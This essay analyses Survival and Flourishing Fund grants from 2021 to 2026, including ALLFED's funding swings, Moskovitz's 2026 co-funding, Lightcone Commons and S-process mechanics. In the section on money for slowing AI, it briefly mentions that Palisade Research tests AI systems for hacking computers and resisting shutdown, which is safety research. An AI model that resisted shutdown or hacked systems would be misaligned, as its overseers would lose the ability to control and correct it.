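SFF recommended $1,159,000 for ALLFED in early 2023, one of the larger grants of that round. ALLFED received nothing in the second 2023 round. In 2024 it got $113,000, of which the Freedom Track recommended $65,000 and the simulated average evaluator $49,000 (SFF rounds these figures, so they don't sum exactly). The six Main Track recommenders, who directed most of the money, gave it nothing. In 2025 the panel recommended $30,000, less than the $40,000 ALLFED already had from a speculation grant.

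That year ALLFED made an emergency appeal to avoid deep cuts to its programs.

Much of the damage from grants like these comes from their unpredictability. From 2021 to 2023, SFF recommended an average of $913,000 a year for ALLFED. A group that spent this amount each year and had no other donors would have had no savings at the end of 2023. With only $113,000 for the next year, it would have had to dismiss most of its staff.

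| | Spends $913,000 a year | Spends $577,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| SFF money, 2021–2023 | $2,740,000 | $2,740,000 |
| Left at the end of 2023 | $0 | $1,009,000 |
| Left at the end of 2024 | −$800,000 | $545,000 |
| Left at the end of 2025 | −$1,683,000 | about $0 |

A group that spent $577,000 a year would have used almost exactly what it received over the five years. But nobody could have calculated that figure in 2023, because it is an average that includes the two bad years. The group would also have had to save more than a third of the money while SFF was being generous, and recommenders may see a large reserve as a reason to give less.

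Open Philanthropy often made grants for two or three years, and it gave Lightcone and CFAR exit grants when it stopped funding them. SFF judges most applicants afresh in each round and promises nothing about the next one, so it can quickly drop weak projects and move money to better ones. A grantee with a second large funder can usually absorb a loss of SFF funding, as AI Impacts could in 2024, when Open Philanthropy still owed it money. ALLFED had to make a public appeal. SFF's offer to ALLFED rose again in 2026, to as much as $673,000 with matching funds, but this came too late to help anyone who had already lost a job there.

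## The 2026 grant round, in which Dustin Moskovitz gave alongside Jaan Tallinn

The better offer ALLFED received in 2026 came mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, who had joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main round. Two years earlier, Moskovitz's foundation had stopped supporting the rationality community, and he had written that he no longer wanted to be responsible for it. His largest grant in the round, $3,011,000, went to Lightcone.

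### More than twice the expected money

SFF had estimated that the main round would distribute $14 million to $28 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now expects it to distribute $63.64 million. The 115 rows for the round in its grant table add up to slightly less, $63.14 million:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, without conditions | $25.11 million | 40% |
| Tallinn, matching pledges | $9.00 million | 14% |
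| Moskovitz | $29.03 million | 46% |

Moskovitz attached no matching terms to his grants. If the grantees collected none of Tallinn's pledges, Moskovitz would have paid 54% of the total.

When applications opened, Tallinn was the only named funder, so the estimate was presumably for his money alone. It was fairly accurate by that standard, since his unconditional grants fall within the range and the pledges bring his total to about $6 million above it. Moskovitz's funding accounts for the rest of the excess.

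Tallinn's own giving hardly changed. He was the only funder of the 2025 round, which the fund expected to distribute $34.92 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). His 2026 total was $34.11 million. Moskovitz's money therefore replaced Tallinn's in some rows, such as those for agent foundations, without reducing what Tallinn spent on the round overall. Tallinn was also funding three smaller SFF rounds that year, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million planned for each.

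The panel had much more money to direct but little more time. SFF planned for twelve recommenders, as in 2025, an average of $5.3 million each. Zvi Mowshowitz, serving for the fourth time, wrote about the round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). Recommenders are supposed to spend 30 hours on a round, and he has sometimes spent several times that. This time there were over 200 applications, even after SFF removed those without an initial endorsement, and he thought the process "was clearly breaking down". He was still confident that there was enough good work to fund, and would have been happy to see his choices get far more money than the round had.

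### What Moskovitz added

| Organization | Tallinn | Tallinn's matching pledge | Moskovitz | Moskovitz's share of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $178,000 | $493,000 | $3,011,000 | 82% |
| Palisade Research | $482,000 | | $1,360,000 | 74% |
| PauseAI Global | $1,017,000 | | $480,000 | 32% |
| AI Safety Camp | $90,000 | $28,000 | $137,000 | 54% |
| ALLFED | $19,000 | $92,000 | $562,000 | 84% |

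Lightcone received the largest offer in the round. Moskovitz's part alone was almost as much as Lightcone had received from all its donors in 2025, and slightly more than Open Philanthropy's last award to it, which had to cover two years. Unless another very large gift arrived, Moskovitz was Lightcone's main funder in 2026.

Tallinn's part was worth less than the amount recommended because he was still withholding half of each recommendation to recover his 2024 advance. If that rule covers only his own money, Lightcone would get $89,000 from him without conditions, plus up to $246,500 in matching funds. The withheld $335,500 would go toward the advance, leaving about $42,000 to repay on the assumptions used earlier for the 2024 and 2025 grants.

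AI Safety Camp got $90,000 from Tallinn without conditions, as it had in 2025. Moskovitz gave $137,000 to the program, which his foundation's advisers had turned down. His grant was enough by itself to pay the basic costs of one camp.

ALLFED's case is less clear. Without Moskovitz, it could have counted on only $19,000, but as with the agent foundations grants, Tallinn might have given more if he had been the only funder.

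### Money for slowing AI down

PauseAI organizes protests and campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its global organization received $1,497,000, two thirds of it from Tallinn, who also gave $38,000 to the German branch. Palisade Research received $1,842,000. It tests AI systems for behavior such as hacking computers or resisting shutdown, and explains the results to officials and the public.

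Moskovitz's support for both groups fits what he was saying about AI. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* article published on November 19, the day Anthropic went public. Moskovitz told the newspaper that AI was "moving too fast" and that Anthropic and its competitors should "slow down and stop racing". His $10 million gift to MIRI is also consistent with that view. His support for PauseAI does not necessarily mean he shares all its demands, since asking companies to slow down is milder than asking governments to stop them.

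Moskovitz was an unusual donor for such a group because he was an early investor in Anthropic and had been a nonvoting observer on its board. According to the article, he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit.

### Grantees that only Tallinn funded

Tallinn gave something to every project on the list, but Moskovitz gave nothing in 45 of the 115 rows. About $15 million of Tallinn's money, or 44%, went to these projects. The largest offer among them was to METR, which measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. It got $775,000 and a matching pledge of $1,426,000. Others included:

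- the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, with $1,305,000;
- the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, with $807,000;
- the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), with $552,000 and a pledge of $274,000;
- the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage, with $295,000;
- Pronomos Capital Management, for education and advocacy about self-governing jurisdictions, with $250,000;
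- CFAR, with $5,000.

Moskovitz gave $542,000 to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and $896,000 to SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics. Both were Open Philanthropy grantees, so he didn't leave out every group that already got his money through Good Ventures. Such funding could still explain why he left out GovAI, a longtime Open Philanthropy grantee.

Politics or reputation may have influenced a few of Moskovitz's decisions not to fund a group. He is one of the largest Democratic donors in the United States and might not want to support a family-values think tank or a movement for private cities. Yet he gave $785,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, three times as much as Tallinn did. He also gave $25,000 toward an inside history of Leverage Research, a controversial group with ties to the rationalists. A donor worried about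 his reputation would probably not have funded that. Reputation also seems an unlikely reason to leave out METR.

He also wasn't avoiding rationalists in general, given the size of Lightcone's grant. CFAR's $5,000 is weak evidence either way, since such a small amount suggests that hardly anyone on the panel wanted to fund it.

The most likely general explanation is that the two men trusted different recommenders. If they had deferred to everyone in the same proportions, each man's share would have been roughly the same from grant to grant. But Moskovitz paid 97% of the $315,000 for Apollo Research and less than 1% of the unconditional money for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group. Many of the 45 projects he didn't fund may have been ones that his preferred recommenders ranked too low. He may also have ruled out some projects or fields himself, and SFF's table doesn't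 show which reason applied.

### A personal gift and a foundation's policy

SFF lists Moskovitz himself as the funder. In other rounds it has named foundations when they gave the money, so this was probably not a Good Ventures grant. Good Ventures' October 2025 update reopened some fields but did not mention rationality community building, and a gift from Moskovitz does not show that the policy has changed since then. Coefficient Giving's staff may be no freer to recommend a grant to Lightcone than they were in 2024.

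Moskovitz's personal giving is not completely separate from his giving through Good Ventures. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, based on a conversation with Tuna, notes that Good Ventures has no staff of its own and that she and Moskovitz work closely with Coefficient Giving. The couple's preferences determined the policy. But a personal grant from Moskovitz does not commit Tuna, and it doesn't require Coefficient Giving to investigate the grantee or defend the choice.

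Moskovitz's SFF giving was also small compared with the foundation's. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. That grant is larger than Moskovitz's total giving through SFF in 2026.

Some of Moskovitz's earlier complaints may help explain why he chose SFF. In 2024 he had said that more donors could share the work of deciding on grants, explaining them and defending them. In this round another donor also funded every project he funded, and a panel outside his organization evaluated the projects. This arrangement doesn't resolve his objection that donors remain responsible for money they give through an intermediary. He may have decided that Lightcone's work was worth the trouble, especially if he had become more worried about AI, but the grants are consistent with other explanations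 too.

A second large funder clearly helps grantees, but both funders may be exposed to the same shock. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, suspects that the fortunes of Tallinn and Moskovitz both depend heavily on AI companies. He asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Another comment was that a crash might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That may be true of the field as a whole, but an organization with only a month of reserves would still need money to pay its staff.

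### From Lightspeed Grants to Lightcone Commons

In 2026 both men also agreed to give through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Lightcone runs. It grew out of Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka launched in 2023 to make the S-process faster and open it to donors besides Tallinn.

At first, Lightspeed looked a lot like the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF noted that the two programs ran at the same time with similar applicants, and that Tallinn was the largest funder of both. Habryka wrote in *Launching Lightspeed Grants* that people with SFF speculation budgets could use them for quick grants to Lightspeed's applicants. One reader was "super confused" about how the programs were related and could find little difference except speed, since Lightspeed aimed to decide within 60 days, though it also used different recommenders. Habryka later stopped working on Lightspeed, largely because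 Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for everything Lightcone did except LessWrong.

Habryka announced the successor in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026). He expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million and hoped to run another every three months. His provisional list of funders was:

| Funder | First round |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
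| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $3 million and at least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| ARM Fund, which makes grants to reduce AI risk | About $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $300,000 together |

That comes to about $24.3 million. Moskovitz's share may have been especially important, because without it the other donors would have offered about $9.3 million, slightly less than Tallinn's condition required. Moskovitz was prepared to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.

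The platform uses the S-process, and funders can also pick projects themselves. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in the round.

Suppose a funder giving $10 million wants a project to have up to $100,000, and one giving $5 million wants it to have up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger funder pays about $67,000 and the smaller one about $33,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, bringing its total to about $83,000. If the smaller funder left, the larger one would pay the full $100,000 and have about $33,000 less for other projects.

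Habryka dropped several of SFF's rules. Applicants don't need a speculation grant to get full consideration, evaluators can ignore fields they know little about, and there are no special tracks or special treatment for matching pledges. A commenter pointed out that, because the same donors now give through several channels, it would be very strange for a grant from Coefficient Giving to count as the outside money that triggers a matching gift from Moskovitz.

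The platform should also be faster than SFF, whose rounds take six to eight months. A reader calculated that applicants might still wait two to five months, which seemed slow to them. Habryka answered that the average would be closer to two months after the first round, and that he hoped to start monthly rounds in early 2027. Funders can give trusted people a budget for immediate grants, which work much like SFF's speculation grants. If the next round awards the project money, that money first refills the budget.

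No funder can veto another's grant. The platform's site, Lightcone Commons, says that funders often "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees", which is close to Habryka's old complaint about Good Ventures. Moskovitz can accept the no-veto rule more easily than he could in a fund that pooled everyone's money, because he pays only for projects that he or his chosen evaluators want. He might still get some of the blame if another donor's choice caused a scandal.

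### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

The Long-Term Future Fund, which had once helped CFAR avoid major cuts, joined the first round as it was giving away the last of its money. Its managers had decided to step down. They closed the fund rather than hand it over because they thought donors had trusted them personally and that a new team should build its own reputation under a new name.

The managers said that other funders now made many of the same kinds of grants, and they thought they could do more good by spending most of their time on other work. They did not cite a shortage of money. The head of the fund also found that some of the most promising grants, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Over time, these risks had limited which grants the fund would consider.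 Lightcone Commons suited these grants better because it can pay individuals and companies as well as charities.

The managers planned to distribute up to three quarters of the remaining balance themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to a successor called the Transformative AI Fund. If the roughly $2 million in Habryka's list was the full three quarters, the fund had about $2.7 million left and the successor would start with about $700,000. The managers also moved most of their pending applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' consent.

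Small applicants may get fewer separate opinions of their work. AI Safety Camp had already found that Habryka judged its applications to both SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. Now that fund's managers were spending most of its last money on a platform that he ran and where he was also an evaluator. The Transformative AI Fund partly makes up for the loss because it has its own head and takes applications from individuals at any time.

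### Lightcone as grantee and grantmaker

Funders on Lightcone Commons pay fees of 5% on top of their grants, 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. On a $20 million round, Lightcone would earn up to $600,000 and the evaluators up to $400,000. Four such rounds a year would bring Lightcone as much as $2.4 million, more than the $1.7 million in donations that LessWrong and Lightcone's other nonprofit projects needed in 2025. Actual income would be lower, because Lightcone gives large funders a discount and, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, charged the Long-Term Future Fund nothing. Lightcone also has to pay for staff, software and the checks it makes before sending out money.

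If the platform succeeds, Lightcone will depend less on grants to itself and more on keeping the platform's funders satisfied. Tallinn and Moskovitz were expected to supply about 60% of the money in the first round. Both also give to Lightcone directly, and Tallinn holds the mortgage on its campus.

Habryka has several roles as well, running the platform, recruiting the evaluators and serving as one himself. His staff rate every application from one to five stars before the evaluators read it. One reader asked whether this would steer money toward applications the staff prefer. The effect could be large, since evaluators don't have to read every application and will probably start with the highly rated ones.

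The first evaluators included Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI, and a senior employee of Epoch AI. Several work for organizations that need donations. The launch post mentions no recusal rule like SFF's and says evaluators may recommend any organization, so they could apparently recommend their own employers, or Lightcone. The main protection is that funders can see nearly all the evaluations and simulate where their money would go before committing any. This should work well for funders who spend the ten hours Habryka suggests for those who don't yet trust any evaluator, and less well for funders who defer to a familiar name.

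Mowshowitz's endorsement of the platform should carry slightly less weight for a similar reason, since an evaluator who directs $3 million earns $60,000. But Mowshowitz makes a reasonable case that new donors need something like it. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were about to become rich enough to give away large sums, and he expected most of them to be too busy to investigate charities. He thought that without help they would mostly choose safe, well-known organizations or give their money to cautious foundations, and would miss small or strange projects. He also worried that the money could distort his and the other evaluators' thinking, though he had not seen this happen at SFF.

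## How SFF's priorities and procedure affected which work survived

In 2025 SFF recommended $30,000 for ALLFED, which was appealing to the public to avoid deep cuts. The same panel offered up to $1.6 million to MIRI, which had more than a year's spending in reserve. SFF clearly did not give most to whoever needed it most, and the organizations that lost a large funder fared very differently:

| Organization | Funder lost | Stated reason | SFF's share | Other money | Outcome |
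|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone | FTX, November 2022; Open Philanthropy, October 2023 and June 2024 | Bankruptcy; Good Ventures wanted to work in fewer fields | About 30% of donations in 2023, 11–21% in 2025 | Rich individuals, public appeals, venue income | Shrank, then received a large gift from Moskovitz in 2026 |
| MIRI | Open Philanthropy, after its 2020 grant | None published | Under 1% of spending in 2021–24; a pledge worth 23% of spending in 2025 | Two cryptocurrency gifts, savings | Turned from research to policy and publicity |
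| CFAR | Open Philanthropy, February 2020 | None published | Largest known funder in 2021 and probably 2022, little since | Fees, venue, private donors | Long pause, small restart |
| AI Impacts | Open Philanthropy, no new grants after 2023 | None published | About a third of the two funders' total in 2023, nothing in 2024–25 | Remainder of a two-year grant | New SFF grant in 2026 |
| MIRI's agent foundations team | MIRI, June 2024 | Too little hope of results in time | $1.67 million to the wider field in 2025 | Other grants, small donors | Work continued in small groups |
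| AI Safety Camp | FTX, November 2022 | Bankruptcy | $30,000 in 2022–24, very probably the main funder in 2025 | Small donors, unpaid work | Nearly closed twice |
| Center for AI Policy | Not known | Not known | One grant of $288,000 in 2024 | Not known | Closed in 2025 |
| ALLFED | SFF itself, 2023–25 | None published | Grants fell by 97% | Emergency appeal | Larger SFF offer in 2026 |

The only organization that closed had received SFF money the year before, while MIRI and CFAR survived for several years with almost none. Tallinn's beliefs, the design of the S-process and a willingness to risk embarrassment might each partly explain SFF's choices.

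### What Tallinn wanted to fund

Tallinn has worried about AI for much longer than most donors. In *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, Kahn (2020) described him as the technology investor who had arguably done the most about that danger. He was also early to consider legal limits on the hardware behind AI, an idea that gives Palladium's *'We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power'* (2019) its title.

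Tallinn publishes a list of philanthropic priorities to guide SFF's recommenders. One part, which probably dates from 2024 or earlier, covered restrictions on AI: liability laws, labeling requirements, certification of data centers, "speed limits", veto committees and a global off-switch. In 2025 a critic told him that most of these would put little pressure on AI companies, which could find loopholes or take over the committees. The critic suggested paying for local campaigns against new data centers. Tallinn agreed that the list badly needed an update and passed the criticism on to the people drafting one. Recommenders may support work outside the list and sometimes do, according to Longterm Wiki, which has a copy of SFF's home page.

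Many of the large grants fit these priorities. In 2025 the AI Policy Institute, MIRI, Palisade Research and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund got $5.1 million between them, 15% of the round. All four press for limits on AI or warn officials about its dangers. CFAR, which no longer tells donors that it will help with AI risk, got nothing in the round, and ALLFED, which works on food, got very little.

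Open Philanthropy put a lot of its money into research. It expected to spend $40 million on technical safety research after its call in early 2025, more than SFF's whole round that year. It also funded policy research, and its grants list includes $2,995,207 for GovAI in February 2025 and $5,423,018 for an AI governance program at Oxford. SFF offered these two $756,000 and $311,000, respectively, in its 2025 round, so the two funders' priorities overlapped considerably.

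Tallinn and Moskovitz also both made some of their money by investing in Anthropic's first funding round. Tallinn, who now funds several groups that want to stop companies like Anthropic, describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that this is open to criticism, and says he hesitated because he might seem to approve of the company. He argues that Anthropic would have raised the money anyway, and that his giving grows with his wealth and matters most if AI advances quickly.

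Tallinn's beliefs are a much better explanation of which causes SFF favored than of which organizations it funded. By early 2024, MIRI's first objective was an extremely restrictive policy, an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people. That year's panel gave MIRI $54,000, and the next year's offered it thirty times as much. Tallinn's views can't have changed enough in a year to account for the increase. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted binding rules on advanced AI, got one modest grant.

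The amount he could give also depended on markets. For 2024 he had committed to give at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price for a unit of ether, which came to $42 million. He funded $51 million in grants, plus $2 million for administration and software. He says his giving is limited because much of his wealth is hard to turn into cash. When asked whether he had a plan for spending the rest before advanced AI arrives, he said no. He was too unsure of the timing, and even if he knew that money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't obvious to him what to spend it on.

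### How one supporter can outweigh the average

The S-process rewards strong support from a few people more than mild support from everyone. Suppose six recommenders direct $100,000 each. Each favors a different small organization that could use $100,000, valuing it at 6 points per dollar while the other five value it at zero. All six also value a large institute, which could use the whole $600,000, at 5 points per dollar.

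| Applicant | Its supporter's value | Everyone else's value | Average | Grant under the S-process | Grant if the average decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six small favorites | 6 | 0 | 1 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Large institute | 5 | 5 | 5 | $0 | $600,000 |

In the example, each recommender in the S-process spends everything on a favorite, so the institute gets nothing even though all six think well of it. A committee that averaged its members' opinions would give the institute all the money. SFF reduces this difference slightly by including a simulated average evaluator, which directed about 10% of the money in 2025. With that share in the example, the institute would get $60,000 and each favorite $90,000.

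The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published table for 2025 suggests that the effect is large. Of its 88 recommendations, 57 include nothing from the average evaluator. These 57 total $16.8 million, almost half the round's total.

The typical recommender might still have funded some of the 57. The average evaluator had only $3.58 million to allocate and takes account of money others have already given, so it may have passed over MIRI partly because the Freedom Track had already offered it so much. SFF also reports the figures by track, not by person, so two or three people may have supported money that came from a single track.

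An applicant that depends on one recommender's support also depends on that recommender being on the panel. In 2021, Tallinn looked for recommenders with varied perspectives, both new and returning, and then made part of the final selection at random. The most influential recommender in that round directed about twice as much money as the least influential.

Having one supporter on the panel helped an applicant much more in 2021 than it did later. In 2021 the panel had more money than good applications. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, any member who controlled the whole sum would have handed back a substantial part of it. An applicant mostly needed one recommender who thought a grant was better than nothing. By 2024, Mowshowitz reports, there were more than twice as many applications, and they were consistently better. He knew his share would run out before he had funded even the groups he most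 wanted to support, so an applicant had to be near the top of some recommender's list. That may help explain why CFAR and ALLFED did so much better in 2021 than in 2024.

Mowshowitz also strongly marked down training programs in 2024, partly because he expected other recommenders to favor them. If several people on a panel reason this way, a program they all like can end up with nothing. He was right that others would favor training in general, since they funded MATS, but AI Safety Camp, which he thought highly of, got no main-round grant that year.

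SFF's procedure isn't designed to rescue organizations in trouble either. *SFF is very suboptimal* points out that nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. It also argues that recommenders pay too little attention to how many months of funding an applicant has left. In 2026, applicants could expect to wait about five months after the deadline for a decision. Speculation grants are advances that can help sooner, but they also depend on finding a supporter. Someone from SFF's side replied to the essay that speculators had approved over $8 million of these grants in April and May of that year.

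### Recusal, and MIRI's pledge in 2025

SFF's recommenders often have to recuse themselves because the community is small. Oliver Habryka estimated that about half of the recommenders had historically been unable to recommend money for Lightcone because he and his colleagues were friends with many of the people SFF tends to choose.

How much money an organization loses to recusals depends on the recommenders who remain. Suppose six recommenders would each have given Lightcone $100,000, and three have to step aside. The other three may make up the difference by giving $200,000 each if they have money to spare, but if they have equally good uses for it, they will stop at $100,000 and Lightcone will lose half. Mowshowitz wrote after the 2021 round that recusal mattered less than one might think, because other people often made up the difference. Money was plentiful then, and Habryka's more pessimistic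 view probably fits the later rounds better. Even so, the Main Track recommended $1,245,000 for Lightcone in 2025, its third-largest amount for any applicant.

The hardest case for the recusal rule came in 2025, when Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were both on the Main Track panel. Under the 2021 rules, the panel voted on each declared tie to an applicant, and recused members could not direct money to that applicant or join most of the discussion about it. SFF's 2025 announcement does not restate these rules or list who was recused.

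The published figures are consistent with a panel that followed the rules, since nearly all of MIRI's money came from the Freedom Track and very little from Bourgon and Soares's own track. However, SFF reports that recommenders often judged applications outside their own track that year. The Freedom Track also had over four times as much to direct as in 2024. Mowshowitz, who served on it both times, had explained in 2024 that MIRI's needs were larger than his budget. The bigger budget is a simpler explanation for the pledge than a favor to two colleagues.

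Two parts of the process are harder to check. The first is speculation grants, which a single speculator can approve anonymously. MIRI had already received $215,000 of its total this way. The second is how the average evaluator treats recommenders who have stepped aside, which SFF doesn't explain. If it counts them as zeros, a well-connected applicant loses support for no good reason. For example, if all twelve recommenders value a group at 6 points and two have to step aside, the average falls from 6 to 5.

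A similar case preceded MIRI's in 2021, when Habryka served on a panel that recommended money for Lightcone. Recusal would have kept him from directing any of that money himself, but recommenders could still trust people they had often worked with.

### The Freedom and Fairness tracks

SFF added these tracks in 2024 to bring in work that its usual panels might neglect. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) explains that some values are championed mostly by one side of politics, so a bipartisan panel can give them too little weight even if they would benefit everyone. Each track had three recommenders strongly committed to its value and an expected budget of $1 million to $3 million.

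The Freedom Track asked for projects on free speech, privacy, property and the right of different territories to govern themselves. The Fairness Track asked for projects on monopolies in AI, discrimination, and access to AI for people outside rich countries. SFF said neither track was meant to support left- or right-leaning politics in general.

The Fairness Track brought in newcomers. Nine groups on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published 2024 list have no speculation grant listed, although such a grant was the normal way into the round. Eight of them got money from the Fairness Track, and none got any from the Main or Freedom tracks. Several were university projects, including one at Brown and one at Berkeley. These eight received $1.87 million of the $2.26 million that the Fairness Track directed. SFF lets recommenders invite applications and consider ones that no speculator has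 backed, so the Fairness recommenders may well have found these groups themselves.

The Freedom Track widened the pool less obviously. Mowshowitz found that few applications made a strong argument about freedom. When he asked how much freedom should count, he was told it should count for something but not exclude everything else. He ended up considering every application and ranking the explicitly freedom-focused ones higher. One drawback was that he could compare notes with only two other recommenders.

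By 2025 the Freedom Track's label described its funding even less well. The track's recommenders directed $13.99 million, but applications aimed only at freedom got $1.11 million from the whole panel. The track's main effect was to give three more people large budgets, which gave applicants more chances to find a supporter. It was the only source of money for 17 of the 88 recommendations, including those for AI Safety Camp and ALLFED. The Fairness Track's share of the money meanwhile fell from 12% to 5%.

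### Grants that might embarrass another funder

Lightcone is the clearest example of an organization that others valued but could not fund. Good Ventures had ruled out funding it, even though an Open Philanthropy grantmaker thought well of LessWrong. SFF kept recommending money for Lightcone.

SFF also supported work in two other fields that Good Ventures had reportedly left. In 2025 it recommended $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, and $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a fertility company. At least two recommenders publicly disowned the Ovelle grant. The S-process makes such grants easier because recommenders don't have to defend choices they opposed and can stay anonymous.

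With Lightcone's grant, the three came to $2.8 million, or 8% of the round. No grant on the list is clearly for insects or wild animals, causes that Good Ventures had also dropped. Only two of the 88 recommendations had a mark of public disagreement, so the recommenders did not find most of the list embarrassing.

Reputation explains the other cases poorly. Open Philanthropy had doubts about MIRI's research, wanted better evidence of CFAR's results, and denied that it had turned down AI Safety Camp because of the protests. In all three cases SFF funded work whose quality another funder doubted, which takes some independence but is different from funding work that the other funder privately admired. Moskovitz later gave more than Tallinn did to Lightcone and the Foundation for American Innovation.

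*SFF is very suboptimal* reports that in 2026 SFF was trying out eligibility rules meant partly to keep it from funding a large share of advocacy projects. It complains that the rules confused applicants and wasted evaluators' time. Such rules would mainly affect groups like those on the restrictive part of Tallinn's list, so SFF does not automatically fund work that other funders avoid.

The overall pattern of grants also counts against a strong version of the claim. One reader sorted the 89 organizations he counted in the 2025 round by cause, using their work over the previous two years. Some worked on two causes, so he calculated a low and a high figure for each cause and took the midpoint:

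| Cause | Best estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | 86% |
| Biological risks | $2.6 million | 7% |
| Other global catastrophes | $0.2 million | less than 1% |
| Everything else, including fertility, longevity and forecasting | $2.1 million | 6% |

The AI share would be 82% on his low figure and 89% on his high one. He thought earlier rounds had spread money more widely, with more going to work on nuclear war and general resilience, though he had not analyzed them as closely. ALLFED's falling grants are consistent with that view.

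Many of the groups in the 86% share for AI had another large funder, so SFF was not simply a fund for organizations that others had rejected. GovAI and the Oxford program had much larger grants from Open Philanthropy. Two groups also had matching pledges on terms that an organization nobody else would fund could not have agreed to. GovAI accepted a pledge of $696,000 that required it to raise almost $2.8 million elsewhere, and FAR AI, another research group, would have had to raise about $2.9 million to collect its pledge.

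### Useful variety or a social circle

SFF's defenders can point to Mowshowitz, who in 2024 gave more weight to applicants he thought the rest of the field would find hard to fund. He marked down large grants to METR because everyone already knew its work was good. If one funder controls most of a field's money, its mistakes affect everyone in the field, so a second funder that makes different mistakes is useful. For example, MIRI's leaders had given up on agent foundations research and Open Philanthropy's guidelines discouraged much of it, but SFF paid several researchers to continue. If the pessimists are wrong, the field will still have people who know the subject.

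A critic could reply that the lone supporter may be mistaken. Suppose a project is worth 3 points per dollar, and twelve honest recommenders give estimates from 0 to 8. The one who estimated 8 will want to fund it, even though the others were right to be less impressed. With over a hundred applications, this will happen often, and projects that other funders rejected for good reasons are especially likely to benefit. Tallinn can reduce the budgets of recommenders whose judgment he doubts, and a good discussion may correct some errors. But the panel changes every round, and the results of a theory grant may take ten years to appear, so he has little evidence of recommenders' judgment when he sets their budgets.

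SFF has also done a poor job of preserving varied work. Unusual work needs steady funding to survive, but SFF gave ALLFED over a million dollars in one round and nothing in the next.

Few other neglected groups seem to have been next in line for S-process funding. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated how the 2025 panel would have spent another $15 million, the money went largely to well-known organizations. METR would have gained $1.21 million and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund $840,000, but MIRI only $160,000. ALLFED does not appear on the list, which leaves out the smallest additions.

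There is also good evidence for the accusation that SFF supports a social circle. Andrew Critch, who set SFF up, co-founded CFAR and worked at MIRI. Habryka helped build the software and received grants through it. Speculators chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser decide which applications get a full review, and over 95% of the applications that past panels evaluated had received a grant from a speculator. Mowshowitz had so little time in 2024 that he felt most confident when someone he trusted worked on a project or vouched for it. He admitted that this favored insiders and tried to correct for it, but doubted he had done enough.

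If SFF had existed to look after its friends, it would have treated them better. CFAR and MIRI were at the center of its social circle, yet SFF's table shows no general support for MIRI from 2021 to 2023 and none for CFAR from 2023 to 2025. Lightcone, MIRI, the agent foundations researchers, AI Safety Camp and ALLFED together got about 14% of the 2025 money, and that figure includes ALLFED, which was never part of the circle.

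Personal connections probably matter most in getting a group noticed. Friends on the panel must recuse themselves from voting on a group, but a group that nobody there knows may get only a quick look. Groups are best placed when panel members know and trust them but are not close enough to have to recuse themselves. The Fairness Track helped some outsiders in 2024, and SFF's 2026 rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own expert recommenders, were meant to reach more of them. Applicants to those rounds still needed a speculation grant to guarantee consideration.
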